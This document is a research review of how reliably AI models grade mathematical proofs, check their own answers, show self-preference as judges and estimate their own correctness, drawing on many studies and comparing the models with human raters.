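Google DeepMind's results on competition mathematics vary greatly with how they are measured. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes three automatic grading tasks. In the easiest, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared a solution's final answer with the known correct answer. It accepted 1 of the 275 answers that experts had labelled wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 they had labelled right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written some of the solutions itself, but this hardly mattered because it was given the correct answer.

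IMO-GradingBench is much harder. It contains 1,000 solutions to 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with grades from human experts. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four grades are about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time. A version of Gemini that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad scored 50.2%, although its mistakes were smaller on average. Google's internal models wrote the solutions, so Gemini was close to judging its own work.

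The third, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. On IMO-GradingBench, without a reference solution or guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 44.3% of solutions in the right class.

Part of this contrast comes from averaging. The correlations compare each model's average score over 30 problems, not its scores on single proofs. If a grader were typically off by two points out of seven and its errors were independent, its average over 30 proofs would be off by only about 0.4 points. ProofAutoGrader is therefore a reasonable tool for ranking models, but Luong and colleagues recommend human verification when the grade of an individual proof matters. They found that it sometimes missed serious logical errors and marked down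 correct proofs that took an unusual approach. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which uses the same grading prompt, reports that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, so Olympiad medallists and mathematicians also graded two complete runs for that project.

Even cheap models grade proofs fairly well when given a correct proof and a rubric. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave both to three open-weight models and compared their pass-or-fail verdicts with human ones on 200 of the IMO-GradingBench solutions. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cost between a hundredth and a quarter as much. With only 200 solutions, though, the test could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

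On all 1,000 solutions, Grayzel got the fewest false passes by requiring all three cheap models to agree. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed this way. On the smaller sample, a majority vote did no better than the strongest of the three models alone, though Grayzel had expected it to do best. The models probably missed many of the same errors.

### What a reference solution and a rubric add

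Luong and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the reference solution helped. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave the grader help one piece at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions to 90 hard Olympiad problems, and human evaluators graded them. Gemini then graded the same solutions, first without help and then with more at each step. The researchers repeated the test on competition solutions by 12 models, including Gemini. The table shows the average error in points out of seven.

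| What Gemini received | Its own solutions | Solutions by 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and the solution | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| A similar reference solution as well | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| A reference solution and a basic rubric | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| A reference solution and the best rubric tried | 1.19 | 1.26 |

Without help, Gemini's marks had a larger error than giving every solution the average mark, which would have produced an error of 1.68 on Gemini's own solutions and 1.87 on the others. Better solutions tended to get higher marks, but Gemini almost never gave less than 3, even to solutions that deserved 0. It was much better at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, so a model can evidently be a useful pass-or-fail judge even if it is bad at giving partial credit.

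A reference solution helps because the judge can check a proof partly by comparison. It can look for a mistake where the proof contradicts the reference, and it doesn't have to solve the problem to see what a proof needs. Mahdavi and colleagues gathered solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics and had Gemini pick the group of solutions most similar to each proof. The similarity matters because a correct proof can differ from the reference.

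The rubric addresses a different problem by setting how many points each step is worth. Gemini wrote the rubrics by dividing a reference solution into its main ideas and splitting seven points among them. On the solutions by 12 models, the rubric reduced the error far more than the reference solution had. Extra computing doesn't explain the gains, because averaging several attempts at grading the same proof brought no consistent improvement for most versions of the grader.

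More detailed instructions don't always help. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite their rubrics to be clearer and more structured. When GPT-4.1 used the rewritten rubric to judge whether other models had complied with harmful requests, its error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. Grading one rubric point at a time helped weaker models, and it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. It didn't help GPT-4.1, which could already keep track of a long list.

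Gonzalez and colleagues go further and argue that better rubrics will do little for proof grading. When they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation, the correlation between its grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had used the more permissive rubric, so even a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have graded some proofs differently from them. The test therefore can't show whether a better rubric would improve a judge. Mahdavi and colleagues' results suggest that a better rubric can help, at least for partial credit.

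This help came from people who had already solved the Olympiad problems and from biologists who had already listed what a good answer should contain. A model checking its answer to a new question has no such solution or list, which matters for the forecast. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judge models fail on problems they can't solve themselves, which are the problems where a self-check would be most valuable. A reference solution would also help human raters, but none of these studies measured by how much.

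### Which people the models have beaten

| Human raters | Task | What the model had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Estimating a typist's score | The average and spread of all scores | GPT-5-mini was far more accurate |
| Administrative assistants | Grading school essays | An expert rubric | GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate |
| Research assistants with little biology | Grading biology answers | An expert checklist | GPT-4.1 was probably more accurate |
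| Paid code reviewers | Finding bugs in ChatGPT's code | Special training as a critic | The critics caught more bugs but invented some |

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the specially trained checker with web search also beat the crowdworkers by about thirteen points. In each of these cases, the model had a clear standard, outside information or training for the task. The people were mostly crowdworkers or office staff, and only the code reviewers were professionals.

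The mathematics studies can't show that a model outperforms experts, because they treated the experts' ruling as the truth and a model could at best have matched it. In the clearest examples of self-checking, GPT-5-mini rated its own job applications and Gemini graded its own 90 proofs, but neither study had ordinary raters judge the same work.

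## Experiments on models judging their own outputs

A model that grades its own answer relies on the same knowledge it used to write that answer, so tests on other models' work may overstate how well it can check its own.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, including ones the models had written. They compared the models' abilities to produce a good answer, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what is wrong with a bad one. Larger models were usually better at criticising their own work, even though its flaws were harder to find. But even large models seemed able to detect some flaws that they didn't mention in their criticisms.

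A year later, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own reasoning and revise it if necessary. Without outside feedback, accuracy tended to fall, because the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Earlier experiments had looked more promising, partly because the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which isn't possible when the answer is unknown.

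### Accepting one's own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models check their own answers to questions about medical images. The questions came from five datasets and covered, for example, which organ a scan shows or whether it contains an abnormality. In a fresh session, each model was given the image, the question and its own answer, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

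On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Other figures in the paper imply that they accepted about 81% of their right ones, so a model's approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. If a model is right 41% of the time, roughly the average in one experiment, about 44% of the answers it accepts are right.

Medical images seem to be an unusually hard case. The five models the team compared accepted their own wrong answers less often on samples of ordinary images, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

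To test whether the models were simply lenient with everyone, Jin and colleagues had all six judge the same 20,394 wrong answers without telling them which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each producer's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. For a model that accepts half of other models' errors, that would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

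This needn't be favouritism. A judge that solves the question again and accepts any answer that matches its own would also accept its own right answers more often, and these models did. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was 17.6 points. The difference between the two gaps is statistically significant, but much of it comes from one model, Gemma-4. For the other five models, the difference averages only about 3 points.

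A model that gets a question wrong rarely gets it right by working it out again. When the team hid the wrong answer and asked again, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only 8.3% were right.

Showing the model a proposed answer causes a different problem, because the model may accept any answer it is shown. In 255 cases where one of the models, Phi-4, had accepted an answer, the team proposed a conflicting answer instead. Phi-4 also accepted the conflicting answer in 73% of these cases. When one answer was yes and the other no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

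The team got better results by making the model check one visible detail instead of the whole answer. Their procedure, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the model has already accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
2. Without seeing the image, it turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as which lung has fluid around it.
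3. In a fresh session, it sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. It matches this observation to one of the two answers without knowing which came first. If it picks the original answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the model withdraws it.

With this procedure, the models accepted about 45% of their wrong answers, or 40% according to another table in the paper. They also accepted fewer right answers, about 64% instead of 81%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

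MirageCheck needs about nine model requests per answer, so its advantage might have come from the extra computation. A smaller test on two of the datasets compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%, which suggests that asking a more specific question matters more than asking repeatedly.

Acting on poor self-checks can make a model's answers worse. The team had the models answer, check and revise for five rounds, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, much as Huang's results would suggest. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up both wrong and accepted. With MirageCheck, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so the better check prevented the decline but hardly improved the answers. The instructions may have contributed to the decline, because they asked for a "corrected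 answer" even when the check had approved the old one.

These figures don't measure how often the most capable models would approve their own mistakes. The six models tested have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and the largest models have far more. The six were also instructed to give their verdict before their explanation, so they had little chance to reason first. But the experiments do show that starting a fresh session and hiding who wrote the answer aren't enough to make a self-check independent, because neither changes what a model knows, whatever its size.

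### Frontier models and their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three much stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote 200 step-by-step solutions to recent problems from mathematical Olympiads and similar competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or followed from an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

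The three models also judged every step, including their own. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, Gemini 83.4% and Claude 70.6%. Claude erred mainly by being too lenient. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps but also about 56% of the incorrect ones.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models', probably because its errors were harder to find. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three judges to catch, including Claude itself. Unlike Jin's team, Pandit and colleagues didn't adjust statistically for these differences in difficulty, so the models could still be slightly worse at catching their own errors.

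The difference was clearer on correct steps, where Gemini accepted 93% of those in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. A model can presumably follow its own style of reasoning more easily, which would make it less likely to reject good work when checking itself.

The judges did worse when they had to find the first wrong step, which someone repairing a proof needs to know. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 70.6% when the researchers asked it directly for the first error. It rose to 76.7% when GPT-5 judged every step and the researchers used the first step it rejected as its answer. For Gemini, the same change raised the score from 52.5% to 66.1%. Judging each step probably makes it harder for a model to skim.

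Pandit and colleagues also compared, for each problem, the share of steps a model got right with the share of its own steps it judged correctly. The models nearly always did better as judges, and the researchers conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one.

This is a low standard, however, because a judge that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the producer was. A model scores higher as a judge than as a producer whenever it rejects more wrong steps than right ones, even if it misses most of its errors.

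### Why the target moves

The contrast between Gemini's errors and Claude's fits a broader pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge their own and one another's answers. The better a model was at answering, the harder its errors were to catch. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much more capable model.

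To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. The low figure may partly reflect mistakes that Qwen models share. But nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, including two that reason at length before giving a verdict.

Weaker models contradict themselves, make arithmetic slips or never reach a final answer, and a judge can notice such faults without being able to solve the problem. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently, so the whole solution looks sound. An automated analysis of the wrong answers confirmed that obvious faults become less common as models get more capable.

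Errors in the answer keys may exaggerate the trend. The key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model's answer differs from it than when a weak model's does, so a judge that accepts the strong model's answer may be right. *Variation in Verification* doesn't report how often this happened.

The effect can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose an older model gets 30% of its answers wrong and the judge catches 68% of those errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 96 are wrong and accepted. If a newer model gets 10% wrong but the judge catches just 17% of those errors, 83 wrong answers are still accepted. The newer model makes two thirds fewer errors, but the number the judge misses falls by only 14%.

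Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they used GPT-4o to filter other models' answers. On one group of fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. Filtering cut this lead to 2.5 points because GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's errors.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers to them, so a model that gets better at a task also tends to get better at checking its own work. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematical problems the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, which leads them to reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. This kind of error appeared in 39% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.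 The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may exceed 65%.

The forecast therefore depends partly on whether models become better judges faster than their errors become harder to spot. Human raters face the harder errors too, and their skill doesn't improve with each new model, so a model could overtake them even if it catches a smaller share of its own mistakes than its predecessor did. The forecast also requires knowing how ordinary raters' accuracy changes as the models producing the answers improve, which neither *Hard2Verify* nor *Variation in Verification* measured.

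### Bias or merit

Researchers disagree about how much judge models favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. But a summary has no single right answer, and a model might prefer its own summary because that summary is better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers to distinguish bias from justified self-preference. Eleven models compared their own answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with answers from seven other models, judging each pair in both orders. To identify undeserved self-preference, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

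When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the mathematics test MATH500, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 912 of those. In the other 40 pairs, it chooses its own answer 34 times. Then it is right in 96% of the cases where it chooses itself (912 of 946), but it catches only 6 of its 40 errors. The 96% mostly reflects how good the model is at mathematics, but someone relying on the self-check also needs to know how often it catches errors.

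Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even those 40 pairs can mislead. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so its verdict may be little better than a guess, whoever wrote the answers. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any preference that remained couldn't be self-preference, so they subtracted it.

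The table shows how often four judges favoured the worse answer, based on the probability they gave to each choice. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge and task | When the worse answer was its own | When another model wrote it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
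| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, including those by Panickssery's and Chen's teams. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. In the rerun of Panickssery's experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own. However, that result depends on GPT-5's judgements of which summaries were inferior.

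Some of the results that lost significance may still reflect real bias, because strong models give few wrong answers to study. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers by 9.4 points more than other models' wrong answers, but with only 29 examples the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Models also differed widely from the averages. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction, so greater capability didn't remove the bias in this group, although it did reduce the number of wrong answers on which the bias could do harm.

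The correction doesn't make the self-checks more accurate. If a model chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, the person relying on it is misled whether the cause was favouritism or uncertainty, so the uncorrected rate matters more for the forecast. The cause matters when choosing a fix, since disguising the author might reduce favouritism but won't help a judge that can't tell which answer is right.

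Jin's team also used other models' wrong answers for comparison, yet found a large own-error effect in all six models. Their results may differ from Roytburg's because the tasks were different. Jin's models saw one answer and could accept it simply because it matched what they already believed, while Roytburg's judges saw a better answer next to the worse one, which gave them a reason to reconsider. In the study of university-level proofs described earlier, judges with a rubric showed almost no favouritism towards their own model family.

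### What makes a self-check better

Models often judge their own outputs better when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues compared judges that answered immediately, judges that first reasoned step by step, and models specially trained to reason at length. The judges that answered immediately were the most likely to choose their own wrong answers, and the specially trained models were the least likely. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent after adding their control, and in Qwen models step-by-step reasoning seemed to increase self-preference. But they only tested ordinary models told to reason step by step, so their result is weak evidence about models trained to do it.

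*Hard2Verify* also provides evidence that longer reasoning helps models check work. Its score combines the share of right steps accepted with the share of wrong steps caught, and drops sharply if either is low. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. GPT-5 improved by 12% from its lowest setting to its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Extra time seems more useful for one careful check than for many quick ones, which fits the earlier calculation that repeated checks add little when they miss the same errors.

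New information helps if it bears on the point in dispute. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five of their models, all small, to check claims about whether a marked area lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The models were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Even when given the deciding coordinate, the models often failed to use it.

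Special training may also help, as with OpenAI's code critics, but it needs human ratings good enough for the model to learn to catch errors it would otherwise miss.

A developer can also have a different model do the checking. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues, which found that checking works particularly well when the two models come from different families. But the checking model also has to be a good judge. Claude Sonnet 4 was independent of GPT-5 and Gemini but poor at finding their errors.

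The type of mistake the substitute makes also matters. Among the medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92% of its own wrong answers and about 97% of its right ones, so its approval barely helped distinguish between them. Phi-4 accepted only 46% of its own wrong answers, but also rejected more than a third of its right ones. If Phi-4 checked HuatuoGPT-Vision's work, it would probably catch many more errors but also reject many right answers.

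Anyone who wants to settle the forecast would have to say whether "AI systems" means individual models or whatever a developer builds out of several models. A check by another company's model counts as a system checking its own work only under the second definition. Under that definition, the developer can avoid much of the own-error problem by choosing a capable judge that makes different mistakes.

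## Whether models know when they are right

The self-knowledge reading of the question only requires a model to judge its own performance more accurately than people judge theirs. People misjudge themselves too, so even the small medical models that accepted most of their own wrong answers could in principle meet this standard.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be accurate in two separate ways. It can match the success rate, which is calibration, and it can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is discrimination. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right:

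| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Score the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 7.0 |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | 9.8 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its three wrong answers from its correct ones. Model B's confidence scores imply almost perfect accuracy, but rejecting every answer with a score below 97% would catch all three of its errors.

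Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B scores 1.

Model B's fault is easier to fix than Model A's. With enough labelled answers, a developer can learn that "95%" from Model B means "probably wrong" and convert its figures. No conversion helps with Model A, because it gives every answer the same figure. The developer needs labels because nobody can establish a model's calibration only from its own signals.

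### Reading confidence from probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures of self-knowledge that researchers still use. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read its confidence directly instead of asking the model to state it. The Anthropic team first tested this on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave its answers matched the model's success rate well. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the match much worse.

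For their first measure, P(True), the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to "True". Without worked examples, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts also improved the measure on short questions, but helped less on code and mathematics.

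The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before the model gives one. The team had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times and trained it to predict how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. They also changed with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the prediction rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers supplied an encyclopedia article containing the answer.

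P(IK) transferred unevenly to other kinds of task. When models were trained on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for completing stories. Calibration on new tasks was often poor even where discrimination was good, and the models were mostly underconfident.

Later work confirms that P(True) depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open-weight models in six languages. The average calibration error ranged from 27 to 37 percentage points, depending on the test. On two of the three tests, having a model answer in the language of the question made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones but did not improve its calibration.

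Most users never see these probabilities and have to rely on the confidence a chatbot states in words, which can be much less informative. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model stated a confidence above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, although the underlying probabilities helped to separate the two. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that GPT-4o gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Rechecking only the five less confident answers would have found four of the 71 errors.

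### Two games that don't ask for confidence

A model can write convincingly about its own uncertainty because it was trained on a lot of human writing about uncertainty. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided relying on what models write about themselves by adapting experiments in which animals can decline a difficult trial. He tested 17 models from six companies on science and general-knowledge questions, after recording which questions each model got right.

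In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is to maximize the team's right answers. Suppose the model and its teammate each get half of the questions right, and the teammate is equally likely to be right on any question. Delegating at random would leave the team at 50%. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get wrong could raise the team's score to 75% by delegating only those.

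A model could also delegate sensibly by picking out questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, its length and, for the science questions, people's ratings of its difficulty. Where a model's probabilities were available, he also controlled for its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still delegated more of the questions they had previously got wrong, and newer models generally did so more than older ones. But the effect was weak, as the correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3. For the best model, the correlation between this decision and the uncertainty in its earlier probabilities was nearly 0.5. The models also misjudged difficulty from superficial features of the questions. For example, several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number,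 although they were better than average at those.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two partners, by 5.4 points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. Poor self-knowledge could explain the other results, but so could a reluctance to delegate. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so they may have had useful information about their errors without acting on it.

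The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question it has answered before and told that its answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. To succeed, it must give a different answer. Because small changes in wording can change an answer by accident, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission".

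After this correction, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded without predicting their own answers, for instance by choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. Predicting its own answers is also less relevant to the forecast, since a model can do this without being able to predict whether those answers are right.

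No people played either game, so the results can't show whether the models know themselves better than people do.

### Predicting success on tasks

If a model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, a developer could send those tasks to a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan and colleagues had models estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. They switched off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

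On longer work, models don't seem to benefit much from seeing how the task is going. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents, which are models that carry out many steps with software tools, were also overconfident. When their confidence fell, it fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop didn't help predict failure.

Asking a model about its abilities in general is even less informative. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a psychological questionnaire. The models rated statements from 1 to 4, such as one saying that they can usually handle whatever comes their way. One Qwen model scored 10 out of 40 when it had done no task and 30 after answering three maths questions. Grok 4 scored 31 every time, the highest overall, yet left important details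 out of its summaries. The study is a weak test of self-knowledge, though, because all ten models got every maths and common-sense question right. Only the summaries could show whether higher self-ratings went with better work.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from programming to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and also such things as the effort the task had required and its ability to do it. These more specific ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors at least as well as confidence did. Effort ratings were most useful on problems that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were more useful when the model had to recall facts.

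For each model, the best rating had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, on average. Some of this gain probably comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating too consistently for that to explain all of the gain, and it still helped predict errors after the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

Models could also decline questions from a hard set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question and 32.2% of those it chose to answer. The latter figure rose to 41.5% when it first considered its confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%, because it rarely declined questions it would get wrong. Its advance ratings were still informative, so a developer could do better by using them to decide which questions it should answer than by letting the model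 decide.

### How well people judge themselves

People are fairly easy to beat at judging their own performance. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan's 2014 synthesis of earlier meta-analyses found only a moderate relationship between how people rate their abilities and how they perform. But rating an ability in general is different from estimating a score on a test one has just taken, and the second is more relevant to the forecast.

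*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on five tasks. Prolific crowdworkers and the free versions of several chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified rough sketches, and answered two sets of trivia questions. One set was about an unnamed university, so nobody could look up the answers. Afterwards, both groups estimated how many they had got right, and the people earned a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and actual scores, in percentage points.

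| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | 16 | 9 | 11 | – | – |
| Oscar winners | 18 | 14 | 9 | – | – |
| Sketches | 12 | 18 | 67 | – | – |
| General trivia | 17 | 16 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| University trivia | 14 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 12 |

Chatbots estimated their own scores significantly better than people did in five of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in four. The differences in the other five were too small to be conclusive. Claude Sonnet's estimates were better than people's on both tasks it attempted. Gemini's estimate on the sketches was by far the worst. It identified about one of the 20 sketches on average but estimated that it had identified 14.

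The chatbots did somewhat better on discrimination. When Cash and colleagues pooled all the answers on each task, chatbots had a significantly higher AUROC than people in five of the 14 comparisons and never a significantly lower one. But people and chatbots were both often close to chance. On general trivia, people scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet, the best chatbot, scored 0.65. On the sketches, people scored 0.79, slightly above both chatbots. People did significantly better than ChatGPT on the sketches when the researchers calculated each participant's AUROC separately.

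People also learned more from doing the sketch task. Their estimates were closer afterward, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini got worse. A person can notice whether an answer came easily, and Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack such cues. After the general trivia, however, both Claude models improved their estimates and people didn't.

Some of Claude Sonnet's lead there reflects how poorly people did. Each of the 22 questions had two options, and people got 11.5 right on average, barely better than guessing. If every participant had estimated a score of 11, they would have been off by about 1.8 questions on average, instead of 3.7. Claude Sonnet was off by 1.4. Its scores were also easier to predict, because 100 runs of the same model vary less than 110 different people.

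Cash and colleagues collected their last data in March 2025, so newer models might do better. But the models Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested include several from late 2025, and their stated confidence was still too high almost everywhere.

### Whether a model knows something that others don't

A model could predict its errors by detecting that a question is hard for most models, in which case another model could predict them just as well. It might also have information about its own memory that no other model has, which researchers call privileged access.

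Kadavath and colleagues found weak evidence in 2022 that a model's prediction of whether it knows an answer reflects its own knowledge. They compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK), the probability it gave that it knew the answer, was 46%, and the second model's was 41%. On the questions that only the second model got right, the first model averaged 41% and the second averaged 48%.

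Larger comparisons have mostly found no advantage for self-prediction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, across five families of models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting other models'. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a related test in which two models learned to predict how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model predicted its own changes no better than the other model did after training on the same records.

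In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest why such tests find so little. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe's only input was the internal numbers that a model computes while processing the question. Some probes used numbers from the model that would answer, and others used numbers from a different model of similar size.

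Across all questions, a model's own numbers gave little or no advantage in predicting whether it was right. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so information about one model's success usually applied to the other too. When the researchers looked only at questions where exactly one of the two models was right, the model's own numbers gave better predictions on factual questions for every model and dataset, by about 5%. In mathematics they still gave no consistent advantage.

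This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have stored but the same mathematical problems are hard for all of them. But the 5% probably overstates the practical benefit, because when exactly one model is right, any information about the other model's success is misleading, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The three main models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a probe may detect information that a model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

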